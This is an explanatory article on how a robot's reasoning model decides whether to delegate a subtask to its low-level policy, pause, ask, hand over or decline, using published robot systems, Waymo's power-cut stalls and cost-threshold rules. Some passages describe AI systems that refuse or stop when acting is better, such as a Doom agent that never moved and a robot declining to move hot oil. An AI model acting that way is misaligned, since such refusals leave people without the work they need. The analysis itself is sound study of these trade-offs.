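# When a robot's reasoning model should delegate to its low-level policy, pause, or hand the decision to a person

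## How a reasoning model and a low-level policy share control of a robot

Robots that follow spoken or written requests often run on two neural networks at once. The upper network is usually a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. It interprets the request based on the robot's surroundings and breaks it into steps. The lower network turns each step into movement of the arm and gripper. Many humanoid robots now have this "dual-system" architecture, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Engineers call the upper network System 2 and the lower one System 1. More descriptive names are *reasoning agent* and *low-level policy*. A policy is any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next.

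A step, or *subtask*, is short enough to state in a few words, such as "pick up the green cup". For each subtask, the reasoning agent can *delegate*, or let the low-level policy carry it out. It can also pause to look again, ask the person what they meant, hand the work to a person, or decline. This choice is the *routing decision*. How freely a robot can make this decision depends on how its engineers connected the two networks, and published designs differ in this more than you would expect from their shared vocabulary.

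### Clearing a table

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built a two-layer system that is easy to follow because the layers communicate in plain English. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) tested it on chores including clearing tables, where dishes go into one bin and rubbish into another.

Suppose a person says "clear the table". The upper model receives the request and images from cameras on the robot's base and wrists, then writes a short command, such as "pick up the paper cup". The lower model receives this command instead of the original request, along with the camera images and the current positions of the joints and gripper. It outputs an *action chunk*, which is the next $H$ actions, $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$. On the single-arm robot in these experiments, each action is a list of seven numbers. After the robot executes the chunk, the lower model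 uses new camera images to produce another chunk for the same command.

After one second, the upper model runs again on fresh images and writes a command, which may repeat the last one or be the next one. If the person speaks, the upper model runs immediately. So when someone calls out "that's not trash" while the gripper holds a bowl, the next command is to put the bowl back.

Control returns to the upper model on a timer. Shi and colleagues considered having the system detect that a command was complete before choosing another, but found that the simple timer worked well. The demonstrated skills in their data mostly last one to three seconds, so the upper model can usually revise its command at least once before a skill ends.

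Both layers in Hi Robot start from the same model of about 3 billion parameters and run on one or two consumer graphics cards. NVIDIA's humanoid model, described in *GR00T N1* (2025), is smaller and faster. It has 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the vision-language part, which runs ten times a second. The action part issues 120 actions a second, computed in chunks of sixteen. Each chunk takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute and lasts about 133 milliseconds, so the next one can be ready before the current one runs out.

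### What the low-level policy learns

The lower layer in these robots is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a low-level policy built on a vision-language model and trained to output robot actions. (The review *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly to include models that output high-level steps.) Engineers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In the most valuable recordings, a human operator performs a task by controlling the robot remotely, and a short instruction labels the task. The model learns to reproduce the operator's actions when given the same images and instruction.

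The recordings used to train a low-level policy may leave out cases where the robot should not move. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA had 88 hours of its own remote-control data. It used a video-generating model to expand this to 827 hours of synthetic footage, and a simulator to add 780,000 trajectories, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstration. NVIDIA kept only the simulated trajectories that ended in success. For the synthetic footage, it told the model that wrote the instructions to propose only physically feasible ones, and it checked the videos for any that did not follow their instructions. These choices are sensible for teaching movement, but they mean that example after example pairs a feasible instruction with a motion that fulfils it. There is no obvious way for such a dataset to include a request for a cup that is not there, paired with an arm that correctly stays still.

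The way a VLA produces its output has the same slant. GR00T N1 and Hi Robot both use a technique called flow matching. During training, the engineers blend a demonstrated chunk with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise back to the demonstration. To act, the robot starts from pure noise in the shape of a chunk and takes $K$ small steps:

$$A^{\tau+1/K} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{K}\,V_\theta(\phi, A^{\tau}, q)$$

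Here $V_\theta$ is the trained network, $\phi$ is what the vision-language part extracted from the images and the instruction, $q$ is the robot's current posture, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). NVIDIA found that four steps were enough. These steps always produce sixteen actions, and the instruction affects only what those actions are. The network can output a chunk that keeps the robot still, but it would need training examples to learn when holding still is right.

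An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data on which the policy was trained, so the policy's past success is weak evidence that it will succeed now. The unfamiliar part may be an object, a wording, a camera angle, or the situation the robot is in. *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfamiliar situation in which a robot was pouring oil into a cooking machine and the bottle slipped in its gripper. The lower layer kept producing action chunks, and the upper layer, a large and slow model, reported the problem only after the arm had reached its pouring position, when the robot could hardly recover. In the same experiments, a plain VLA given unfamiliar instructions tended to reach forward aimlessly or grab the nearest object.

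### Delegation as the start of an option

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions, a delegated piece of behaviour is called an *option*. An option is a sub-policy with a start condition and a stop condition, and textbooks write it as a triple $(I, \pi, \beta)$. Here $I$ is the set of situations in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the sub-policy that acts while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching situation $s$. For "pick up the green cup", a reasonable choice of $I$ would require a green cup within reach and an empty gripper, and $\beta$ would end the option once the cup is in the gripper or the attempt has clearly failed.

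Delegating a subtask means starting an option, but a VLA with an instruction supplies only the option's policy, $\pi$. The start and stop conditions have to come from elsewhere. Hi Robot uses a one-second timer in place of a stop condition, and its start condition is even vaguer. The start condition should depend on *competence*, the probability that this policy completes this subtask in this scene, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their two layers have no information about each other's capabilities beyond what the training examples convey. They leave a closer link to future work, in which the upper model would track how well the lower one completes each command.

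Lin and colleagues encountered the missing start condition in a two-layer system they built for comparison. Its upper model sometimes sent the lower one a command to add green onion to a dish when there was none on the table.

### Where the names System 1 and System 2 come from

The terms System 1 and System 2 come from dual process theory in psychology, which Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. The theory attributes human thought to two interacting processes, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) applied the idea to robots by analogy. It likened running a trained network, which is quick, to intuition, and planning software to deliberation. In people, the two systems differ in more than speed. *Towards Conscious Service Robots* (2025) describes the human System 2 as serial, limited in capacity and dependent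 on conscious effort.

In robotics, the labels "System 1" and "System 2" describe a division of labour, not human cognition. The two networks in Hi Robot have nearly identical architectures, and the main difference is that one outputs text and the other outputs actions. Shi and colleagues even suggest merging them into a single model and separating the two systems only at run time. Calling a robot's upper layer "System 2" does not mean that it evaluates whether to act at all, and in some designs it cannot.

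### Three ways to join the layers

GR00T N1 is a *jointly trained pair* of a vision-language model, which NVIDIA calls System 2, and an action module. The vision-language model takes in the task description and camera images. The action module uses features from that model's twelfth layer, partway through, as it turns noise into a chunk of actions. NVIDIA chose this layer because it gave faster inference and a higher success rate than the final layer. NVIDIA describes System 2 as a "methodical thinking system" that plans the right actions, but it sends the action module only these features, refreshed ten times a second while the robot is on, and no sentences or discrete subtasks.

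This leaves no natural point at which to refuse, because the upper layer never issues a command that it could withhold. Engineers could add a monitor that reads the features and cuts the motors, but it would be another component with its own training and errors. A later version may provide a point for refusal. NVIDIA describes GR00T N1.6 as using its Cosmos Reason model to break instructions into step-by-step plans, and if the steps are separate, a check can run between them.

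Hi Robot is one of the designs that pass *language commands* to the low-level policy. Because the interface is ordinary text, the researchers could replace the upper model and keep everything else the same. When they used GPT-4o, its commands included "pick up bermuda triangle" and orders to grab a new object while the gripper was still full. Hi Robot's own upper model is far smaller but was trained on the robot's data, and its instruction accuracy averaged over 40% higher than GPT-4o's. An evaluator who did not know which system was running judged 20 trials per task for each method. When a human expert typed the commands, the low-level policy worked almost flawlessly.

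Shi and colleagues conclude from the human result that failures come more from reasoning than from movement. That seems right for these tasks, but the expert was told to enter the commands they thought most likely to succeed. They had a good sense of what the policy could do, and the policy had training data for these chores. The result therefore shows how well a VLA can do when someone who knows its limits chooses its subtasks, but it is little evidence of how a VLA would do on subtasks beyond those limits.

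Hi Robot's upper model can attach a remark or clarifying question to its output, which the system reads aloud and removes before passing the rest to the VLA. The model could use the same channel to refuse a request, but its training procedure doesn't teach it to do so. The procedure works backwards from demonstrations. For example, a vision-language model is given a moment at which the robot picked up lettuce and generates a request that might have led to it, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" Every training example built this way therefore ends in a skill that the robot performed.

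In *agent designs*, the VLA is a tool, meaning a function that runs only when the reasoning model calls it. In *VoLo* (2026), a single vision-language model acts as the agent and can call a VLA, perception models, and simpler routines for grasping and placing. Motion runs independently of the agent's reasoning, so the agent can monitor a movement in progress and then continue, switch tools, move on to the next subtask, or recover from a failure. It can also hold the robot still when it needs more time to reason.

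*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) illustrates this structure with a tool list for a robot called the Astribot S1. The agent can call tools to approach an object, shift the base by 3 to 80 centimetres, pick up and place objects, and open drawers. The manipulation tools can use several interchangeable controllers, including π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Another tool asks the user a question and waits for the answer. The agent therefore asks a question the same way it grasps an object, by calling a function, and needs no special mechanism to leave the VLA uncalled. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents of this kind call the right function.

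### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind's current robots follow the agent design. On July 30, 2026, the company announced three models, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that controls entire humanoids, including their legs. With it, Apptronik's Apollo 2 can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and place it in a bin on a low shelf. A second VLA runs on the robot's own hardware without a network connection and adapts to a new two-armed body, typically with fewer than 200 examples. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) places this model in the company's Gemma family. The third model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), is the reasoning agent.

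ER 2 can move a robot only by calling another system. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs, text as the only output, and Gemini 3.5 Flash as the underlying model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare a VLA or a navigation system as a tool and stream live video to the model, which works out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. Because the agent keeps monitoring the video while the VLA moves the robot, control does not quite "return" to it as it does in Hi Robot.

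The stop condition therefore depends on how accurately the agent interprets what it sees. Hansen and Xu report two relevant measurements, both from Google's own tests. In one, the model sorted video frames into five bands of task progress, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, and chose the right band 57.4% of the time. They present this as better than competing models, and guessing would score 20% if the bands were equally common, but the model still misjudged progress in more than two frames out of five. In the other, it had to find the moment at which a key event occurred, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is a long time for a low-level policy such as GR00T N1 that issues 120 actions per second.

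Google also tested ER 2 with a person steering the robot by remote control in place of the VLA. This person stood in for the lower layer, rather than the upper layer as the human expert did in Hi Robot, so the testers could see how well the agent orchestrates when movement quality is not the bottleneck. ER 2 outperformed its predecessor in this condition and with both real and simulated VLAs.

Hansen and Xu write that the model halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear, but its model card includes a warning against using it for safety-critical work. Developers anywhere can use ER 2, but only selected partners can use the two VLAs, so most outside tests of its routing will have to pair it with another company's low-level policy.

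### One model that decides when to reason

OneTwoVLA has only one network, so it fits none of the three designs. Lin and colleagues built it on π0, the VLA that Hi Robot uses as its lower layer. At each step the model first emits one of two markers, which determines whether it reasons or acts. When it reasons, it describes the scene, lists the plan, summarises what it has done and states the next subtask. When it acts, it generates an action chunk based on its latest reasoning. It mostly acts, but it learned to stop and reason at moments the researchers had picked out in the training data: after completing a subtask, on detecting an error, or when a person needs an answer.

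On three cooking and drink-mixing tasks, with 20 trials each, OneTwoVLA succeeded 87% of the time on average, against 57% for π0 alone and 63% for a two-layer system. Lin and colleagues argue from this that a single model coordinates better than two. But their two-layer system used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its upper layer, called at fixed intervals with considerable delay, and they report fine-tuning only the lower layer. Shi and colleagues had already found that a general-purpose model does much worse as the upper layer than Hi Robot's small model, which was trained on the robot's own data. So the 24-point gap may be due as much to the slow, general-purpose upper model as to splitting control between two models.

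Gemini Robotics 1.5, the predecessor of Google's current VLA, also interleaves reasoning with action (*WorldLeague*, 2026). With OneTwoVLA, the robot stops for two to three seconds whenever the model reasons. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose by hand which steps call for reasoning, and they expect reinforcement learning to find better ones.

The marker covers only part of the routing decision because it has just two settings, reason and act. Questions to a person appear in the reasoning text. For example, when told to "cook meat" with two plates of meat on the table, a version with extra training on images and text produced a question about which plate to use. The published procedure repeats until the reasoning text reads "Task Finished" and has no separate exit for a task that the robot cannot do.

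## The choice among delegating, pausing, asking, handing over and declining

When a subtask is doubtful, the reasoning agent has four alternatives to delegating it. It can *pause*, suspending movement in a safe state while the robot gathers more information or makes a better plan. It can *ask* a person what they want and then have the robot do the work. It can *hand over* the decision, or the movement itself, to a person. It can *decline*, leaving the subtask undone and saying so.

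After pausing or asking, the reasoning agent makes another routing decision with more information than before. Delegating, handing over and declining are final for that subtask unless something goes wrong.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use "zone of indifference" to mean the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. A VLA's zone includes almost every instruction, so the reasoning agent has to make the choice. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person.

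### Options that are easy to confuse

Suppose there are two mugs on the table. The robot is asking if it says "Which one?" and then picks up the right mug itself, and handing over the task if the person fetches the mug or steers the arm by remote control.

Driverless taxis fall in between. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that, at a traffic light that has lost power, its car may request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, then drive across by itself. The worker is judging whether a movement is safe rather than stating what the passenger wants. By the definitions above, the car has handed over the decision but still controls its own movement.

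A robot can use a person's answer as evidence without handing over the decision. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that pays for an expert's answer and then corrects it before using it. In the paper's example, a weather model tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high, so its forecast may be worth the fee only after the learner removes the bias. A robot that hears "it's in the left drawer" can likewise check the drawer with its camera before reaching in. It has handed over the decision only if it acts on the answer regardless of what the camera shows.

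Declining a task differs from handing it over because no one else has taken it on. If a robot declines to move a pan of oil off a lit hob and no one is in the kitchen, the oil keeps heating. A refusal can therefore leave the household worse off, even if it looks cautious in the robot's log. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes a similar point about automated decisions in medicine and the courts, that when a model declines to decide a case, someone usually still has to decide it.

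### Safe states and the cost of stopping

A *safe state* is one that the robot can hold for as long as the pause may last without the danger growing. An arm holding a full pot of soup above the floor is not in a safe state, even if it is still. The load strains the motors, someone may walk into the pot, and the arm may drop it if the power is cut. Before the robot can pause, its reasoning model must delegate a movement to the low-level policy, such as lowering the pot onto a worktop, and that movement could also fail.

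*TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) accounts for this problem in the software that runs a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. Most of the robot's skills check for a stop signal as they run and halt within a bounded time. A few, such as standing up, are "atomic" and cannot stop partway. A task also keeps control of the legs after a walk has finished, because its next step may be taking a photograph, which requires the body to stay still. Any other task that needs the legs has to wait.

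The drawback of stopping became clear in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first asked for confirmation and waited in place for a reply. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and cars stood at junctions where traffic was already disorderly. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later.

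Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more there, using the regulator's category for stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says many things besides dark signals can cause such a stop, so this is not a count of cars stuck waiting for confirmation. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a comment from Stanford CIS, so one car's pause made another's more disruptive.

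A robot judged only by its failures can score well by never moving. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested small, fast decision models that play the shooting game Doom and can call on a slower reasoning model. One of the fast models, playing alone, stood still through all three of its games. It never died, so it would have been the best player in the study if only failures counted, but it explored nothing and opened no doors.

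### Choosing the option with the least expected cost

One way to compare the options is to put a price on each of them and on failure. For an option $a$, let $k_a$ be its price, $p_a$ the probability that the subtask succeeds if the robot takes that option, and $F$ the cost of a failure. The expected cost is then

$$C(a) = k_a + (1 - p_a)\,F$$

and the robot should take the option for which this is lowest. For pausing and asking, $p_a$ is the probability of success when the robot delegates afterwards.

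In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot has to fetch a cup. Its low-level policy succeeds 95% of the time when the robot knows which cup to fetch, can see it, and has the skill to grasp it. A failure takes 50 minutes of someone's time, a handover 10, a question 2, and a second look 1. Delegating takes no one's time if it works, and a handover always succeeds.

In case A, the person could equally well mean either of two cups. Delegating without asking succeeds 0.5 × 95% = 47.5% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.525 × 50 = 26.25 minutes. Asking first brings the probability of success back to 95% and reduces the expected loss to 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.5 minutes.

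In case B the robot knows which cup it should fetch, but the cup has an awkward shape and the policy succeeds only 47.5% of the time. Asking a question adds 2 minutes and changes nothing else. In case C the cup is hidden behind a box. Reaching for it blindly also succeeds 47.5% of the time, but a second look from another angle brings the success rate back to 95%.

| Expected cost in minutes | Delegate | Look again | Ask | Hand over |
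|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two possible cups | 26.25 | 27.25 | **4.50** | 10 |
| B: cup known, skill lacking | 26.25 | 27.25 | 28.25 | **10** |
| C: cup hidden | 26.25 | **3.50** | 28.25 | 10 |

The policy has the same chance of success in all three cases, yet the best route is different each time. A reasoning agent that received only the figure 47.5% could tell that it should not delegate, but not what to do instead. It also needs to know how much each option would improve that figure. (Researchers often label the doubt in cases A and C *aleatoric* and the doubt in case B *epistemic*, though they draw the line in different places.)

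A question or a second look is worthwhile when it reduces the expected time lost to failure by more than the time it takes. In case A, the question saves 0.475 × 50 = 23.75 minutes and takes 2. Montreuil and colleagues give the same condition for consulting a paid expert.

Declining also causes a loss, because the subtask is left undone. Suppose that nobody is home in case B, so the robot cannot hand over. If leaving the cup where it is causes 5 minutes of inconvenience, the robot should decline. If the object is the pan of hot oil and the loss from leaving it would exceed 26.25 minutes, the robot should try to move it despite the poor odds, provided that the loss from a failed attempt is still only 50 minutes. With hot oil, that loss is probably far larger.

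### The 80% threshold and Chow's rule

When the only choice is between delegating and handing over, the robot should delegate if $(1-p)F < h$, where $h$ is the price of a handover. Rearranged, this is

$$p > 1 - \frac{h}{F}$$

With $h = 10$ and $F = 50$, the policy must succeed more than 80% of the time. This threshold rises with the time lost to a failure, from 50% at 20 minutes to 90% at 100 minutes and 98% at 500. At 200 minutes it reaches 95%, the policy's best success rate, so when a failure would lose more time than that, the robot should hand over even the easy cups. The robot therefore needs different confidence thresholds for sponges and full pots.

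This rule is older than learned robot control. Chow (1957) derived an optimal design for a machine that reads characters, assigning separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Researchers now call the result *Chow's rule*, and a classifier that may withhold its answer has a *reject option*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in general form. For each input, the classifier finds the label with the lowest expected loss, gives that label if its expected loss is below the loss for rejecting, and abstains if it is above. When an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the classifier should answer only if its best label has a probability above $1 - c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with $c = 0.2$ and a threshold of 0.8. The cup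 example has the same threshold because the loss for a handover is a fifth of the loss for a failure.

A classifier with a reject option usually has one extra label for rejection, as in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), whereas a robot that doesn't delegate can pause, ask, hand over or decline. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two reasons for rejecting. *Ambiguity rejection* applies when the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple. *Novelty rejection* applies when the input is unlike the training data. But both reasons produce the same output, and the classifier doesn't determine what to do next.

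*Learning to defer* brings the person into the calculation. Madras and colleagues train a model to pass a case on when the person who receives it is likely to do better. In simplified notation, the training minimises

$$\sum_i \left[(1 - s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, d_i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $i$, $m_i$ is the model's answer, $d_i$ is the person's, $\ell$ measures the error, and $s_i$ is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing the person's error with a constant turns this back into learning with a reject option. The cup example makes that simplification when it assumes that every handover costs 10 minutes and succeeds.

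Madras and colleagues use a hypothetical melanoma detector to show why a model should consider the doctor's accuracy as well as its own uncertainty before handing over a case. The detector is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule that rejects uncertain cases would send them to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the detector should answer despite its uncertainty.

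### What a robot adds to the problem

A robot's subtasks depend on one another, unlike a classifier's inputs, which are handled separately. If failures are independent, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time on each of five steps completes all five only 33% of the time. When a failure at the last step would ruin the work of the first four, failure does more damage as the task proceeds, so the reasoning model should require a higher probability of success before delegating later steps.

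The harm may also appear long after the decision that caused it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a chain of situations that ends in catastrophe, where every available action leads to the next situation. A monitor that flags the final transition is too late, because the mistake was the action that led into the chain. With an overfull pot, the mistake may be lifting it, so the reasoning agent should ask or hand over while the pot is still on the stove and doing nothing is acceptable.

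*Trial without Error* (2017) calls a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand would prevent it. In the paper's version of the video game Pong, a paddle must stay away from the bottom of the screen, and the overseer can always move it up at the last moment. But once a pot is slipping from a robot's gripper, it is too late to intervene.

Irreversible harm is a problem for the cost rule itself. As $F$ grows without limit, the threshold $1 - h/F$ approaches 1, and no learned policy passes it. The robot also cannot find out its chance of success by trial and error, which works only if you assume that catastrophe is impossible, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out. A related paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), observes that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.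 In both papers the agent asks a supervisor for help, and in the later one it asks when a situation is unfamiliar. The agent then doesn't have to put a number on the harm, but it must recognise what is unfamiliar.

Physical work has more of these irreversible steps than office software does. Blocking an action in software leaves no effects to undo, but *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists dropped objects, collisions and excessive force as events that a robot cannot simply undo. For example, stopping an arm after it has knocked over a glass does not set the glass upright. The paper therefore treats interruption, recovery and human override as separate functions.

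The robot's surroundings can also change while it decides. Montreuil and colleagues assume that getting an answer does not alter the outcome, but in a kitchen, the oil heats up while the robot waits for a reply. Bailo measured this kind of delay in Doom, where the game continued while the slow model reasoned. In the versions that gave the slow model some knowledge of the game and made the player follow its plans, the model was busy for 38–70% of each game. By the time a plan took effect, the image it was based on was typically 9 to 29 seconds old. Few kitchens change as fast as a shooting game, but a person can cross one in much less than 29 seconds.

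Some decisions to stop therefore cannot wait for the reasoning agent. TypeGo handles these with reflexes, short rules that a language model turns into code in advance, such as stepping back half a metre when anything comes within 20 centimetres. In the prototype, handling a reflex added about 50 milliseconds. The reasoning agent can then take longer to decide what the robot should do next.

### Uncertain costs, unreliable probabilities and busy people

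The rule assumes that someone has assigned a loss to every option on a common scale. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when errors and rejections come in different units, as a broken bowl and an interrupted phone call do. They analyse two alternatives. An engineer can cap the average loss on the cases the system handles and have it handle as many as possible within that limit, or fix the share of cases it must handle and minimise the loss on those. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, with a threshold on expected loss. An engineer can therefore set a sensible threshold for delegating without assigning a loss to an interruption. Neither alternative determines which of the other four options to take when the expected loss of delegating is above the threshold.

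Rough estimates are often enough, though. In case A, asking is the best option if a failure loses between about 4 and 160 minutes. In case C, a second look is best if a failure loses between about 2 and 180 minutes. An engineer could misjudge the loss from a failure by a factor of three in either direction and still choose correctly in both cases. The choice is stable because one option solves the problem in so little time. It would be much less stable for a subtask with a success rate near 80% and no useful question to ask.

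Wrong probabilities are a bigger problem. Chow assumed that the noise statistics of his characters were known, but no one knows the exact probability that a robot will grasp a new cup. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities are impossible to know in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

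The harm from a wrong estimate depends on the size of the error and which side of the threshold the true chance of success is on. It is worst when the reasoning agent is confident about a subtask that the policy cannot do. If the agent estimates 88% and the truth is 96%, it delegates either way and loses nothing. If it estimates 85% and the truth is 75%, delegating loses an expected 12.5 minutes, compared with 10 for handing over. If it estimates 95% in case B, where the truth is 47.5%, delegating loses an expected 16.25 minutes more than handing over.

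Bailo's experiments suggest that one model can be more accurate than another yet have confidence scores that are worse at predicting its errors. He gave several fast models 600 questions about what to do next in Doom and passed the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence to the slow model. This raised accuracy from 56% to 75% for one fast model, but only from 60% to 62% for another, which was no better than passing on answers at random. Part of the first model's gain came from choosing it on the same questions, and the gain shrank further when Bailo shuffled the order of the options. He also counted answers as correct if they agreed with a hand-written set of rules. Still, across the fast models he tested, the benefit of deferring closely followed how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An engineer choosing a model to make routing decisions should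 measure that separation as well as accuracy.

The last assumption is that a competent person is available. If the person succeeds with probability $s$, the expected loss from a handover is $h + (1-s)F$, and the robot should delegate when $p > s - h/F$. With a person who succeeds 60% of the time, the threshold in the cup example falls from 80% to 40%. The robot should then delegate in case B, where the expected loss is 26.25 minutes, compared with 30 for handing over. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) estimates competence by training a model to predict whether each expert will be right about a given case. It also allows for limits on how much work each expert can take.

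Waiting time counts against both asking and handing over. In case B, if the person cannot come for more than 16.25 minutes, delegating at 47.5% becomes a better choice than waiting to hand over. In case A, asking remains the better choice until the wait exceeds 21.75 minutes. These figures assume that the robot can wait in a safe state and that each minute of waiting counts as one minute lost, whatever else is happening in the room.

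When many robots share the same helpers, the wait for a reply can be longer than the average suggests. During the San Francisco power cut, many cars requested confirmation at the same time, so the wait was longest when the most cars needed a reply. Waymo had set up its confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and said after the power cut that it was revising them to suit its current scale. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Marking an area gives the cars more information about the dark signals ahead, so fewer need to stop and request confirmation.

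## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a robot's decision

In the cup example, the policy had a 47.5% chance of success whether the request matched two cups, the cup had an awkward shape, or a box hid the cup, but the best response was different in each case. A common proposal is to classify uncertainty as *aleatoric* or *epistemic* and respond to each differently. This works only if the two words have settled meanings, but researchers use them in contradictory ways.

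### The textbook definitions

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance (*alea* is Latin for a die), and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. A dictionary settles the meaning of the word, but even the best model of the coin can only give probabilities. The distinction is usually summarized by saying that more information can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

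A single probability doesn't show this difference. You should give heads 50% if you know a coin is fair, but also if you have no idea how it is biased, because the possible biases average out. To measure your ignorance, you have to keep the possible biases separate and check how much the probability of heads varies between them.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must act immediately even when it is uncertain. The distinction becomes useful when the agent can refuse to act, delay or gather information, and a robot that makes routing decisions can do all three.

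### The decomposition in bits

The standard way to separate the two kinds uses *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome that happens with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose an engineer has $M$ models that all fit the training data and are equally plausible. Model $m$ predicts success with probability $p_m$, and the average of these predictions is $\bar p$. Then

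$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the models' average uncertainty about the outcome, which would remain even if the engineer knew which model was right. The epistemic term is the disagreement between the models. It equals the *mutual information* between the outcome and the identity of the right model, which is how much you would learn about the outcome, on average, by finding out which model is right.

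In this invented example, two models predict whether a low-level policy will manage to lift an object.

| Object | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet plate | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| New tool | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| New jar | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is 50% in every row. For the wet plate, both models predict 50%. For the new tool, the models make opposite predictions with certainty, so one of them is wrong. The new jar is a mixture, since the two predictions differ and neither is certain.

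Robot actions are continuous quantities such as positions, so researchers often use variance instead of entropy. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) splits the total variance of an action into the average variance within each model, which is aleatoric, and the variance of the models' mean actions, which is epistemic. If two policies each place the gripper with a standard deviation of about 1 cm, and their average positions are 6 cm apart, the aleatoric part is about 1 cm² and the epistemic part is 9 cm².

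*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses disagreement between two trained policies to measure epistemic uncertainty and treats the spread of one policy's own predictions as largely aleatoric. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that there are many good ways to grasp a cup. A policy that has learned several of them will have a high aleatoric score even though nothing is wrong with it.

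### Four premises behind the routing rule

The idea of matching a response to each kind of uncertainty came to robotics from classification. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe classifiers that output a set of labels. One label means both kinds of uncertainty are low, and several labels mean the aleatoric kind is too high to choose between them. An empty set means the input is too unfamiliar for any label. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* uses a similar scheme to choose between a small model and an "oracle", which may be a larger model or a human expert. The small model answers when uncertainty is low. The system consults the oracle when reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is high and abstains when irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is high, since an oracle cannot help with an inherently ambiguous query.

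Applied to a robot with two layers, the argument has four premises:

1. The robot's uncertainty is of two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic.
2. Ambiguous requests and hidden objects cause aleatoric uncertainty, and unfamiliar tasks cause epistemic uncertainty.
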